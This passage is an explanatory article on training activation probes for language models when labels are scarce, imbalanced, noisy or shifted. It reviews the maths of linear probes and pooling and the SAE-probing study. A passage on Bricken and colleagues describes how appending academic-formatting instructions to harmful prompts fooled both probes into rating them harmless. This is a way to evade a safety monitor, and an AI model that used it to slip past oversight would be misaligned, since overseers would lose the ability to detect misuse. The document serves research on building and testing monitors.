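# Training probes on language model activations when data are scarce, imbalanced, mislabelled or shifted

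## Probes, and four ways their training data can fall short

A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input and returns a score for some concept, such as whether a message is spam, whether an answer is correct, or whether a user wants help with a cyberattack. Training the probe leaves the language model unchanged. The model already computes its activations to answer the user, so running a probe adds almost no computation, whereas checking every conversation with a second language model can add a lot.

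A probe learns from labelled examples. For the concepts people most want to monitor, those examples tend to be few, unevenly split between classes, partly mislabelled, or unlike the data the probe will be used on. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) call these four regimes data scarcity, class imbalance, label noise and covariate shift.

Neuroscientists used linear decoders on brain recordings before researchers applied the idea to artificial networks. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a linear classifier to each layer of image-recognition networks and compared these classifiers to thermometers, which take readings in many places without changing what they measure. Language researchers then adopted probes to find out which linguistic properties a model's representations carry. By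 the time Belinkov (2021) surveyed the method in *Probing Classifiers*, it was prominent in the field and critics had documented several of its limitations. Researchers began studying truth in 2023, when Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, and Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied the same question with deliberately simple statements. Later work applied probes to monitoring. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to flag conversations that might lead to significant harm, and Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, report work that contributed to probes now running in Google's public Gemini products. In November 2026, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) described monitors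 built into the software that serves a model, which score a response while the model is producing it.

### From a prompt to a score

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a vector, then revises these vectors layer by layer, adding information from the earlier text to each one. The vector for one token at one layer is an activation. It contains d numbers, where d is usually several thousand in current models.

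Building a probe then goes as follows.

1. Collect n texts, label each one 1 (the concept is present) or 0 (it is absent), and run the language model on all of them.
2. Save the activations from one layer. Kramár and colleagues take a layer from the middle of the model; McKenzie and colleagues chose theirs by cross-validation, which means training on part of the data and testing on the rest, in rotation.
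3. Pool: reduce the many token activations of a text, or the scores computed from them, to one.
4. Fit the classifier to the labels.
5. Choose a threshold on separate validation data. A text that scores above it raises an alarm.

Most of the probes in use are linear. They score an activation x by its dot product with a learned direction w, plus a constant b:

score(x) = w·x + b

Linear probes differ in how they arrive at w. Logistic regression turns the score into a probability, p = 1 / (1 + exp(−score)), and searches for the w and b that minimise

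−(1/n) Σᵢ [ yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ] + λ‖w‖²

The bracketed part is the cross-entropy loss, which penalises confident mistakes most. Assigning a probability of 0.99 to a negative example adds 4.6 to the loss, while a probability of 0.6 adds only 0.9. The last term is the L2 penalty, which discourages large weights, and λ sets its strength. Without this penalty, if some direction separates the two classes perfectly, the loss keeps falling as w grows, and the fit drifts towards the maximum-margin direction, which leaves the widest gap between the nearest examples on either side. Marks and Tegmark object that this can be the wrong direction. When a second feature overlaps with the concept's direction but varies independently of the concept, logistic regression tilts away from the concept's direction to avoid the interference.

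Their alternative needs no search at all. The difference-of-means probe, which they call mass-mean, takes the average activation of the positives, μ₁, and subtracts the average of the negatives, μ₀:

w = μ₁ − μ₀

This ignores how widely the examples of each class scatter. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a method that Ronald Fisher published in 1936, corrects for the scatter:

w = S⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where S = (1 − π)S₀ + πS₁

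Here S₀ and S₁ are the covariance matrices of the negative and positive activations, π is the share of positives, and S is the pooled within-class covariance.

Suppose activations had two numbers instead of thousands. The class averages differ by 2 on the first number and by 1 on the second. Within each class, the first number has a variance of 4, the second has a variance of 0.25, and the two are uncorrelated. The difference of means gives w = (2, 1). LDA divides each difference by its variance and gives w = (0.5, 4), so it puts more weight on the second number, which varies less within each class. With either method, the average scores of the two classes differ by 5. But the standard deviation of scores within a class is about 4.0 under the difference of means and 2.2 under LDA, so the two classes overlap much less under LDA.

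If both classes follow Gaussian distributions with the same covariance, nothing ranks positives above negatives better than the LDA direction, as Sadeghi and Becker (2026) explain in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, and logistic regression with unlimited data arrives at the same direction. With fewer examples than dimensions, however, the d × d matrix S has no inverse, so in practice people apply shrinkage, which pulls the estimate towards a simpler, invertible matrix. Marks and Tegmark apply the correction only when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. S describes the scatter in the training set, which may differ from the scatter in new data.

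### Pooling

For a text whose tokens have activations x₁ to xₘ, the four common rules are:

- Last token: w·xₘ
- Mean: (1/m) Σⱼ w·xⱼ
- Maximum: the largest of the values w·xⱼ
- Attention: Σⱼ αⱼ (v·xⱼ), with weights αⱼ = exp(q·xⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q·xₖ)

Last-token pooling relies on the model having gathered the relevant information from the preceding text at the final token. Mean pooling uses every token, so it works well for a concept spread over a whole conversation but badly for one confined to a single phrase. If one token in a thousand scores 10 and the others score 0, the mean is 0.01, while the maximum is 10. But with the maximum, a longer text brings more chances of picking up a stray high score from something harmless.

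Attention pooling, which Kantamneni and colleagues introduced for probes, learns from the data how much weight to give each token. The vector q determines the weights, and the vector v turns the weighted activations into a score. When q is zero, every token has the same weight and the rule is the mean. As q grows, the weight concentrates on fewer tokens. The drawback of this flexibility is that the probe must learn two vectors from the same n labels.

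### Sparse autoencoders

Another option is to leave the classifier alone and change its input. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites an activation x as a much longer vector z in which nearly every entry is zero:

z = f(Wx + c)

W is a learned matrix with far more rows than x has entries, c is a learned vector of constants, and f is a function that sets most of the results to zero. One version of f keeps only the k largest entries, and another keeps only those above a learned cutoff. A second matrix maps z back to an approximation of x, and the SAE is trained to reconstruct x accurately using few nonzero entries of z. These entries of z are called latents, and many respond to something a person can describe, such as mentions of living rooms.

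An SAE learns from unlabelled text, so it uses none of the scarce labels. To build an SAE probe, Kantamneni and colleagues pick the latents whose average values differ most between positive and negative examples, often 16 or 128 of them, and fit a logistic regression on only those. They use an L1 penalty, which sums the absolute values of the weights and drives many of them to exactly zero. If a concept occupies only a few latents, the probe has to learn a few weights instead of several thousand, which should help most when data are poor. However, the SAE's reconstruction is imperfect, and the probe can't use any information the SAE discards.

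### Measuring a probe

The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC or AUROC). For each threshold, the curve plots the share of positives caught against the share of negatives wrongly flagged. The area equals the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Take a probe that scores three positives at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four negatives at 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. That makes twelve positive-negative pairs. The positive at 0.9 beats all four negatives, and the other two positives each beat three, so the AUC is 10/12, or 0.83. No threshold entered into the calculation. The alarms, on the other hand, depend on it entirely:

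| Threshold | Positives caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 4 |
| 0.5 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 4 |
| 0.35 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 4 |

Halving every score leaves the order and the AUC of 0.83 unchanged, but a threshold of 0.5 then catches nothing. For this reason, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) prefer AUC to accuracy when they compare methods in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*. Logistic regression scores have a natural dividing line at zero, but raw difference-of-means scores do not, so no single threshold is fair to both.

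A deployed monitor needs a threshold, and the AUC can hide how the probe performs at a threshold that keeps false alarms to a rate its operators can tolerate. A second probe with the same negatives and with positives at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.25 also has an AUC of 10/12. If the operators tolerate no false alarms, the first probe catches one positive in three and the second catches two. Recall at a fixed false positive rate measures this directly. It is the share of positives that score above a threshold set so that a chosen share of negatives, often 1%, also score above it. McKenzie and colleagues base the choice of rate on what an alarm triggers. False alarms have to be very rare if an alarm affects a user directly, but a much higher rate is acceptable if it only sends the conversation to a slower and better check.

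The measure also has practical limits. With only 100 negatives in the test set, a 1% false positive rate depends on a single example. Even at that rate, false positives can far outnumber true positives when positives are very rare in real traffic.

### The four regimes

Write the training set as n pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), each an activation with d numbers and its label.

Data scarcity means that n is small compared with d. For example, a hospital that wants to flag patients' questions about a drug recalled last week might have only fifteen examples with the concept and fifteen without. Some linear probe can almost always separate thirty points in a space of several thousand dimensions, even if the labels are random. A perfect score on the training set is therefore no evidence that the probe has found the concept.

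In class imbalance, the class prior π = p(y = 1) is far from one half, even if the dataset is large. For example, if ten of 50,000 logged conversations with a customer-service assistant show it revealing another customer's details, π = 0.0002. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) considers a case of this kind in AI safety, where records of normal behaviour are plentiful and incidents of misaligned behaviour are rare. The prior in the training set can also differ from the prior in use. If only the class proportions change, and the positives and negatives each look the same as before, statisticians call this prior probability shift. The probe still ranks positives over negatives as well as it did before, but a threshold tuned to the old proportions may no longer be suitable.

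Label noise means the recorded label ỹ sometimes differs from the true label y. The flip rate is ρ = p(ỹ ≠ y). In the simplest case every label has the same chance of being wrong, and at ρ = 0.5 the labels contain no information. A company that trains a probe for unhelpful answers on its users' thumbs-down clicks will have some of this noise, because some people click carelessly. It will probably also have noise that follows a pattern, as when users mark down correct answers they did not want to hear. Patterned noise is worse in one respect, because the probe can learn the pattern and a test set labelled the same way will count the resulting errors as correct.

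Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), differs between training and use, while the rule that links input to label, p(y | x), stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier for cats and dogs that trains on photographs and then has to sort cartoons. In monitoring, a bank might train a scam probe on messages typed into its app and then run it on transcripts of phone calls. What counts as a scam has not changed, but the probe may be badly wrong on the transcripts because no training examples came from that part of the input space.

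### Text, activations and spurious features

The definition of covariate shift doesn't specify what x is. It could be the text that the labeller reads or the activation that the probe receives, and the same shift can affect the two differently.

Suppose a probe for requests for medical advice effectively depends on one feature of the activation, whether the text mentions medication. Of 100 training texts that mention medication, 80 ask for advice and 20 are pharmacy delivery notices. In use, 10 of 100 such texts ask for advice and 90 are notices. Readers would still label each text the same way, so this is covariate shift at the level of the text. But the chance that a text mentioning medication asks for advice has fallen from 80% to 10%, so the relationship between the feature and the label has changed.

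Tasche (2022) proves in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* that covariate shift carries over to a transformed version of the inputs only if the transformation is sufficient in the statistical sense, meaning that it preserves everything the original inputs revealed about the label. The result assumes that the new inputs fall only where the training distribution also had some probability. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) had focused on invertibility, which is a stricter condition. A probe's input is far from guaranteed to be sufficient, because pooling reduces perhaps thousands of tokens to one vector. The probe then reduces that vector to one number.

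Activations can also shift when a message's meaning and label stay the same. *Latent Undertow* (2026) describes how an ordinary typo sharply changes the activation at the misspelled token, an effect that fades over the next few tokens. A probe that reads only the misspelled token's activation gets an input quite unlike those it trained on.

In the medication example, the full activation may well contain enough information to tell a request from a delivery notice. The probe relied on the mention of medication because that was good enough in training. A feature that goes along with the label in the training data but not in general is called a spurious feature, and much of what people call covariate shift in probing is a spurious correlation that has stopped holding. In a hypothetical example from Marks and Tegmark, the true statements among those like "The city of Beijing is in China" are also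 the ones whose two names are closely associated, so a probe could learn to detect association and appear to detect truth. Inserting the word "not" would flip the truth value without changing the association. *False Sense of Security* (2025) raises the same concern about probes for malicious prompts, and tests it by comparing them with a simple classifier that only counts short word sequences.

How to fix a failing probe depends on this distinction. More examples from the original source repeat the original correlation, so training on them does not push the probe away from the spurious feature. Training on examples in which the feature and the label disagree does, as when the training set includes each statement about a city together with its negation.

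## A test on 113 datasets: sparse-autoencoder probes against ordinary probes

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its latents from unlabelled text, so it should help a probe most when labels are few or poor. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this idea in a paper for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. They also wanted a better way to judge SAEs. Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so researchers had mostly relied on indirect measures, such as how accurately an SAE reconstructs activations. The team chose probing because they reasoned that if SAEs do capture a model's concepts, they should improve results on a practical task where success is hard to fake.

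A little algebra shows what an SAE probe gains and loses. Leaving out a constant, an SAE writes an activation as

x = Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ + e

where zⱼ is the value of latent j, dⱼ is the direction that goes with that latent, and e is the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. An ordinary linear probe with direction w therefore computes

w·x = Σⱼ zⱼ(w·dⱼ) + w·e

So the ordinary probe puts a weight, w·dⱼ, on every latent and also uses the error term. An SAE probe drops the error term and all but k of the latents, but it can set the k remaining weights independently and has far fewer weights to learn.

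The team expected SAE probes to do worse than ordinary probes when clean, balanced data was plentiful, because an ordinary probe can then learn a good w. They expected the benefit of having fewer weights to outweigh the lost information when there were only twenty examples or a third of the labels were wrong.

### The tasks and the probes

The 113 datasets are all yes-or-no tasks. Some are easy, such as whether a text contains the phrase "living room" or whether a piece of code is in Python. The team included others because it expected them to be hard for probes, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one statement follows from another. The texts are between 5 and 1,024 tokens long. Every test set has at least 100 examples, and the average is 1,945.

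For the main experiments, Kantamneni and colleagues used Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google with nine billion parameters, and Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma models. They took the activation of the last token at layer 20 and trained five kinds of ordinary probe on it:

- Logistic regression with an L2 penalty.
- PCA regression, which first reduces the activations to the directions along which they vary most (at most 100 of them) and then fits a logistic regression without a penalty.
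- K-nearest neighbours, which scores a text by the labels of the training activations closest to it.
- XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees.
- A multilayer perceptron, here a small neural network with one to three hidden layers.

Each method was tried with ten settings of its hyperparameters, the options fixed before training, such as the strength of the penalty. Logistic regression had the highest test AUC more often than any other method.

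The team had to choose among many SAEs, which differ in width (the number of latents) and L0 (the average number of nonzero latents per activation). In a preliminary run, width made little difference, while a higher L0 and a larger k both gave better probes. The team settled on the SAE with the highest L0 at each of three widths (about 16,000, 131,000 and one million latents), using k = 128 for performance and k = 16 for probes that are easier to interpret and might overfit less.

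They kept the k latents with the largest difference in mean activation between positives and negatives. This rule depends on each latent's scale. Suppose one latent averages 20 on positives and 18 on negatives, while another averages 0.5 on positives and never fires on negatives. The rule ranks the first higher because its difference is 2 rather than 0.5, although the second may separate the classes far better. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* uses the same rule and notes that normalising by each latent's mean activation would be more robust.

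The rule also uses labels, which weakens the case for SAEs when data are scarcest. With one positive and one negative example, the top latents are those that differ most between the two texts, whether or not the difference relates to the concept. The SAE may well contain a latent for the concept, but two examples aren't enough to identify it among 16,000.

### Choosing a method without looking at the test set

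The team compared methods with a procedure they call the "quiver of arrows", which simulates having to choose one of several available methods before seeing how it performs in use.

1. Train every ordinary probe and compute its AUC on validation data.
2. Take the one with the highest validation AUC and record its AUC on the test set.
3. Add the SAE probes to the candidates and repeat.
4. Subtract the first test AUC from the second.

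For example, suppose the best ordinary probe has a validation AUC of 0.91 and a test AUC of 0.90, and an SAE probe has a validation AUC of 0.93 and a test AUC of 0.88. Without the SAE probe, the procedure records 0.90. With it, the procedure selects the SAE probe for its higher validation AUC and records 0.88, so adding the SAE probe lowers the recorded AUC by 0.02. If the SAE probe's validation AUC were 0.90, the procedure would still select the ordinary probe and the difference would be zero.

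How the team validated depended on the number of training examples:

| Training examples | How they chose |
|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | Train on all examples and compare AUC on those same examples |
| 4 to 12 | Hold out two examples, train on the rest, and repeat for every pair |
| 13 to 128 | Split into six parts and hold out each in turn |
| More than 128 | Train on 80% and validate on 20% |

When many probes are compared on the test set, some will come out ahead by luck, so picking the one with the best test score is an easier way to compare methods but can mislead. The team had made a mistake of this kind. After a two-week sprint on about 60 datasets, they had written that SAE probes were useful when data were scarce or labels were wrong. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a follow-up post by the paper's two lead authors, reports that once they chose methods by validation AUC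 instead of taking the best test AUC, they could no longer tell in advance whether the SAE probe or the ordinary one would be better on the very noisy datasets where SAE probes had appeared to win.

Adding several SAE probes at once biases the procedure, because each has a chance to get a high validation score by luck and be selected over a better ordinary probe. The team acknowledge this, and they also compared SAE probes directly with logistic regression, without a selection step. The SAE probes still had a lower average AUC in every regime.

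### The results of the sweeps

Starting from standard conditions, with balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, the team varied one thing at a time.

| Regime | What they varied | Test data | Outcome for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing | Same kind as training | Chosen in 14 of 113 tasks; slight average loss |
| Data scarcity | 2 to 1,024 examples, in 20 steps | Same kind as training | No average gain at any size |
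| Class imbalance | Positive share from 0.05 to 0.95, in 19 steps | Same positive share as in training | No average gain at any share |
| Label noise | 0 to 50% of labels flipped at random, in 11 steps | Correct labels | No average gain at any noise level |
| Covariate shift | Eight tasks with altered inputs | 300 shifted examples per task | Often worse than logistic regression |

The selection procedure only works if the validation data resemble the test data. Under label noise, the validation labels are noisy too, and under covariate shift, the validation examples come from the old distribution. In these two regimes, the team therefore compared logistic regression directly with a single SAE probe. The probe for label noise used 128 latents from the narrowest SAE, and the probe for covariate shift used an SAE with 131,000 latents whose descriptions are public.

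Results varied widely between datasets. In the three regimes other than covariate shift, SAE probes were the method of choice on as many as 40 datasets at some settings, and under label noise they had the higher test AUC on many individual datasets. But they did worse on others. An SAE probe would be useful to someone who could predict which tasks suit it, but validation AUC did not predict this. The label-noise sweep also used only the simplest kind of noise, randomly flipped labels. The errors in the CoLA grammar dataset, one of the 113, are less random.

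The results for standard conditions, scarcity, imbalance and noise also held on a second model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, at layer 16 and with SAEs of a different design. SAE probes had a clearer advantage on a few Llama tasks than on any Gemma task, but there was again no average gain. The team did not repeat the covariate shift tests on Llama. They used the smaller Gemma-2-2B to compare eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs gave slightly better probes, but the trend was not statistically significant.

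### The "living room" latent

The shifted test sets came in three kinds. Two were harder versions of existing language tasks, one on grammar and one on logical entailment. For three tasks that asked whether a text contains a certain phrase, the team changed the language of the text. For the remaining three, which asked about historical figures (for example, whether a person was a politician), the team altered the spelling of names or substituted cartoon characters.

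Kantamneni and colleagues considered two explanations for the SAE probes' poor results. The probes might rely on spurious latents, or on latents that are relevant to the concept but stop working when the inputs change.

To test the first explanation, they took three tasks on which SAE probes had done badly and trained a probe for each on the eight latents with the largest mean difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described each latent from texts that activate it. OpenAI's o1 then ranked the eight descriptions by relevance to the task and was told to put likely spurious ones last. They retrained the probe on only the top-ranked latent, then on the top two, and so on up to all eight. If spurious latents were causing the poor results, the probes with fewer latents should have done better on the shifted data.

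Pruning from eight latents to one raised the AUC only slightly, by 0.024 on the "living room" task and 0.052 on the entailment task. The main text reports an increase of 0.077 on the politician task, but this should almost certainly be a decrease, because the team conclude from it that the task needs all eight latents, and their appendix lists it as the one task where pruning failed.

The gain of 0.024 is tiny compared with the loss caused by the shift. Latent 122774, which o1 ranked first for the "living room" task, fires on mentions of living rooms. This latent alone has a test AUC of 0.99 on English texts but only 0.64 on the French translations. The team had GPT-4o translate "living room" into 15 languages and measured how strongly the latent responded. It was most active on the English phrase and did not fire on the French one.

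This latent responds to the phrase that defines the task, so it is not spurious in the usual sense. But it represents only the English phrase "living room", which is narrower than the concept. No one could detect this difference from an English training set or from the description, which mentions only living rooms and parlours.

The pruning test relies on those descriptions, and o1's ranking was imperfect. The latent it ranked last, which supposedly responds to laboratory equipment, had the highest AUC of the eight on French texts, at 0.65. The team did not find out why, but they suggest that the latent's description may be poor or that the French test set has a spurious feature of its own. Even with a better ranking, the smallest probe would probably still have performed poorly, because no single latent scored above 0.65.

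The overall result for covariate shift comes from only eight tasks, three of which involve translation. In the earlier sprint, which used similar shifts, SAE probes clearly lost on translated tasks, while most other differences were within the margin of error. Someone whose inputs will shift in style or topic but stay in English has less reason to worry about SAE probes than the average suggests.

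### How a weak baseline made SAE probes look good

These results contradicted an earlier Anthropic report, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (October 2024), which described probes that separate harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues asked readers to treat the work like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting. After training on synthetic prompts, probes on SAE latents did as well as ordinary probes or slightly better on the synthetic test sets, but slightly worse on the human data. Their advantage was clearest on prompts translated into other languages or into encodings such as base64, with an AUC of 0.96 against 0.90 for ordinary probes.

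That advantage is hard to reconcile with a latent that fails in French, but the SAE that Bricken and colleagues used may have had latents for dangerous biology that work across languages. They studied a single concept and had weighted the SAE's training text heavily towards biology. Their probe could also draw on many latents at once.

The two teams also pooled activations across tokens differently. Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token in their main experiments, while Bricken and colleagues took each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt. For the ordinary probe, Bricken and colleagues likewise took the highest value of each of the activation's d dimensions.

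The baseline was weaker than it looked because taking the maximum suits latents much better than raw activations. A latent is zero unless its feature is present, so its maximum measures how strongly the feature appeared anywhere in the text. A single number in a raw activation mixes many features, and a very negative value can be as informative as a very positive one. Taking the maximum of each number separately also produces a vector whose entries come from different tokens, so it may not resemble any activation the model computed. The usual maximum rule avoids this problem because it pools scores instead of activations.

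Kantamneni and colleagues reproduced the effect and then removed most of it by adding attention-pooled probes to the baselines:

| SAE probe | Ordinary probe | Datasets where the SAE probe won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Maximum over tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Either of these, chosen by validation | Last token or attention, chosen by validation | 8.7% |

In the second row, only the SAE probe can use the whole text, so a benefit of pooling looks like a benefit of SAEs. Attention pooling lets the ordinary probe use the whole text too, which improves its performance considerably on some tasks. With attention pooling, the ordinary probe's AUC rose from 0.72 to 0.81 on one hate speech dataset and from 0.78 to 0.87 on recognising places in Manhattan.

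These percentages come from a small number of datasets. The paper mentions 60 randomly chosen datasets, but its results table lists 46, and the three rates correspond exactly to 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. Pooling gave the SAE probes eight more wins, and the stronger baselines then removed five. This is enough to show that the choice of baseline can create most of an apparent advantage, but the remaining 8.7% is very rough.

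*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, similarly limits its conclusion, treating the comparison as direct evidence that baselines matter but not as an explanation for every disagreement between studies, which also differ in models, layers and ways of selecting latents. Gallifant and colleagues, for instance, reported in 2025 that SAE probes did better on safety-related datasets. They pooled over tokens, used all latents, and set each latent to 1 or 0 depending on whether it exceeded a threshold, but compared the result only with single-token baselines. Thresholding made SAE probes worse when Kantamneni and colleagues tried it. SAE probes also did well in a later test on personal data at Rakuten.

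### Objections to the test

At the smallest sample sizes, the selection procedure can barely distinguish between methods. With two or three examples, it compares methods on their own training data, which nearly any probe can separate perfectly. With four to twelve, each round of validation holds out only one positive and one negative example, which a method can only rank correctly, incorrectly or as tied. Many methods therefore reached a perfect validation AUC. The team broke ties between methods in favour of SAE probes, so the procedure mostly picked SAE probes when data were scarcest.

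This rule favoured SAE probes at small training sizes, and the average AUC still didn't rise, which strengthens the negative result. But the rule also partly explains any average loss at those sizes. Someone who uses logistic regression when validation doesn't show which probe is better would lose nothing by having SAE probes available.

The rule also chose among tied SAE probes, taking the narrowest SAE and then the largest k, so with a handful of examples the procedure would usually have selected the probe with 128 latents. The team had included the probe with 16 latents partly because it might overfit less, but it was probably rarely selected when examples were few, which is when overfitting is worst. The L1 penalty may have partly compensated by setting many of the 128 weights to zero.

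In the imbalance sweep, the test set had the same share of positives as the training set. This does not bias the AUC but can make it unreliable. In a test set of 100 examples with 5% positives, each of the five positives accounts for a fifth of the score. The sweep also does not test what happens when the share of positives changes between training and use, and AUC would not reflect the resulting problem with thresholds anyway. Many monitors are also meant to catch incidents that are much rarer than 5%.

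Many of the tasks leave little room for improvement under standard conditions. On 21 of the 46 datasets in the pooling experiment, the ordinary last-token probe has an AUC of 0.99 or more. On some tasks, the probes may succeed for the wrong reason. In three news-topic datasets, a single latent that supposedly responds to mathematical or programming notation reaches an AUC of about 0.99, but the team concluded that it was responding to text length.

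A reader's comment under *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* raised the more basic objection that even an ideal SAE might not win this test. An SAE that reconstructed activations perfectly and had exactly one latent for every feature the model represents at a layer could still lose. The team used one layer for all tasks, and a concept that the model represents cleanly at another layer may be only faintly present at layer 20. Some concepts may have no feature of their own at any layer, and others may combine more features than k latents can cover. In all these cases, an ordinary probe can combine many weak signals, while an SAE probe can use only k of them.

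The team's own results give this some support. On almost all datasets, the SAE probes' test AUC kept rising as k increased, and performance on the politician task got worse with fewer latents. The comment also mentioned that some baselines can combine features nonlinearly, but this probably explains little of the gap, since logistic regression, usually the strongest baseline, is linear.

The use of a single layer is the easiest of these points to check. The team chose layer 20 because the ordinary probes did best there on average, which if anything favours those probes. Someone replying in the same discussion conceded this but doubted that it made a big difference. The *SAE Probes Benchmark*, a software package built from the study's code, now lets anyone repeat the standard, scarcity and imbalance tests with other SAEs and at other layers.

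Existing SAEs are far from ideal. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations built from known features, so every concept to be detected is a feature. The best SAE reached an F1 score (which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct) of only about 0.88, against 0.974 for logistic regression. The logistic regression had abundant labels, so the comparison doesn't test scarcity, but it shows that flaws in the SAEs are enough to produce a gap.

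Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, question whether the latents are meaningful. They trained SAEs in which some parts stayed at or near their random starting values. On a standard benchmark for probing with a few latents, these scored 0.69, compared with 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. In a separate experiment with artificial features, some much rarer than others, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, almost all of them among the most frequent. An SAE may therefore have no latent for a rare behaviour that someone wants to detect.

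Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even the model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage, and that further tuning could improve SAE probes, but they think ordinary probes deserve the same effort. How well an ideal SAE would perform matters for judging SAEs as a scientific tool. For someone who has to build a probe now, the evidence favours logistic regression on the raw activations, with attention pooling as an alternative if the concept could appear anywhere in the text.

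### Using latents to inspect the training data

SAE latents were more helpful for finding out what a probe had learned. One of the 113 tasks is to tell ChatGPT's text from human text. A single latent did this with an AUC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts ended in a full stop more often, and the human texts more often ended in a space, so a probe trained on this dataset can score well by checking the final character.

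The ordinary logistic regression probe could also have revealed this, though the team first thought that only SAEs could. When they ran the probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, the highest-scoring tokens were also mostly punctuation. The two lead authors still found latents much more convenient, because a public website, Neuronpedia, already describes them. They also expect the check with the ordinary probe to miss a spurious feature that is only the second or third most important.

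Bricken and colleagues give a stronger example. One latent that counted heavily towards "harmless" in their SAE probe fired on instructions about academic formatting, such as word limits and italics. These instructions appeared mostly in harmless prompts in the synthetic training data. The team wrote three endings with such instructions and added each to 300 harmful prompts. Both the SAE probe and the ordinary probe rated almost all of the 900 resulting prompts as harmless. The team also used the ordinary probe's largest weights to look for weaknesses. This led them to try phrases of thanks, but these fooled either probe far less often. The SAE latents therefore helped the team find a flaw in the ordinary probe that they had not found from its own weights.

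Peng, Movva and colleagues generalise from this kind of contrast in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. They argue that SAEs may be less effective for acting on known concepts, as a probe does, but especially powerful for discovering unknown ones. A spurious feature in a training set is usually one that nobody thought to look for.

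## Fitting a probe with fewer examples than dimensions

Sparse autoencoders gave no average gain at any training size from 2 to 1,024 examples. Someone with few labels can instead fit the probe to the raw activations more carefully, or change the prompt that produces them.

Suppose there are 100 training examples and each activation has 4,096 numbers. A direction w that scores every positive at exactly 1 and every negative at 0 has to satisfy 100 equations in 4,096 unknowns. Unless the activations are linearly dependent, solutions exist for any labels, and they form a space of 3,996 dimensions. Any vector at right angles to all 100 activations can be added to w without changing the training scores, but it can change the score of a new text by any amount. All of these solutions fit the training data equally well, so the result depends on which one the fitting method returns.

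Hai and Li (2026) prove two relevant bounds in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*. Under the first, no method can guarantee an error rate closer to the best achievable one than a constant times √(k/n), where n is the number of training examples and k is the number of dimensions the activations effectively occupy, which may be far below 4,096. The second applies to linear probes and limits how much the test error can exceed the training error. The number of dimensions does not appear in this limit, which grows with the maximum length of the weight vector w. Keeping w short with an L2 penalty is therefore one way to limit overfitting when there are only 100 examples.

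### What a small sample gets wrong about variance

LDA has a more specific problem because it divides by estimated variances. With 100 examples in two classes, the within-class covariance matrix S has a rank of at most 98. In the remaining directions, of which there are at least 3,998, the estimated variance is exactly zero because no two training examples of the same class differ there.

Adding a tiny constant to every variance makes S invertible, but the result is not LDA. Sadeghi and Becker show that as the constant approaches zero, w approaches the part of the mean difference that lies outside all the within-class variation in the sample. All training positives then get one score and all training negatives another. New examples will vary in those directions too, so their scores will vary within each class.

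Even with more examples than dimensions, the estimates can be poor. The eigenvalues of a covariance matrix are the variances along its principal directions. Suppose all the true eigenvalues are 1. A result that Marchenko and Pastur published in 1967 says that, for large n and d, the eigenvalues of the sample covariance spread over the range

(1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))²

*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues, 2026) calculates this range for n = 20,000 and d = 3,072. √(d/n) is then 0.39, and the range is 0.37 to 1.94, so LDA would give some directions five times as much weight as others for no reason. With 1.22 million examples, the range narrows to between 0.90 and 1.10.

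For n = 100 and d = 4,096, √(d/n) is 6.4, so the nonzero eigenvalues lie between 29 and 55 and the rest are zero. The sample covariance is therefore badly wrong in every direction.

### Shrinkage from LDA to the difference of means

Shrinkage replaces S with a weighted average of S and a much simpler matrix:

S(a) = (1 − a)S + a·m·I

Here m is the average variance per dimension, I is the identity matrix, and a lies between 0 and 1. The probe's direction is w = S(a)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀). At a = 0 this is LDA. At a = 1, S(a) = mI, so its inverse only rescales μ₁ − μ₀, and the probe has the same direction as the difference of means.

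Intermediate shrinkage raises the small variances and lowers the large ones. For example, the two-number activations from the background section have class differences of 2 and 1 and variances of 4 and 0.25, so the average variance m is 2.125.

| a | Weight on first number | Weight on second number | Second ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (LDA) | 0.50 | 4.00 | 8.0 |
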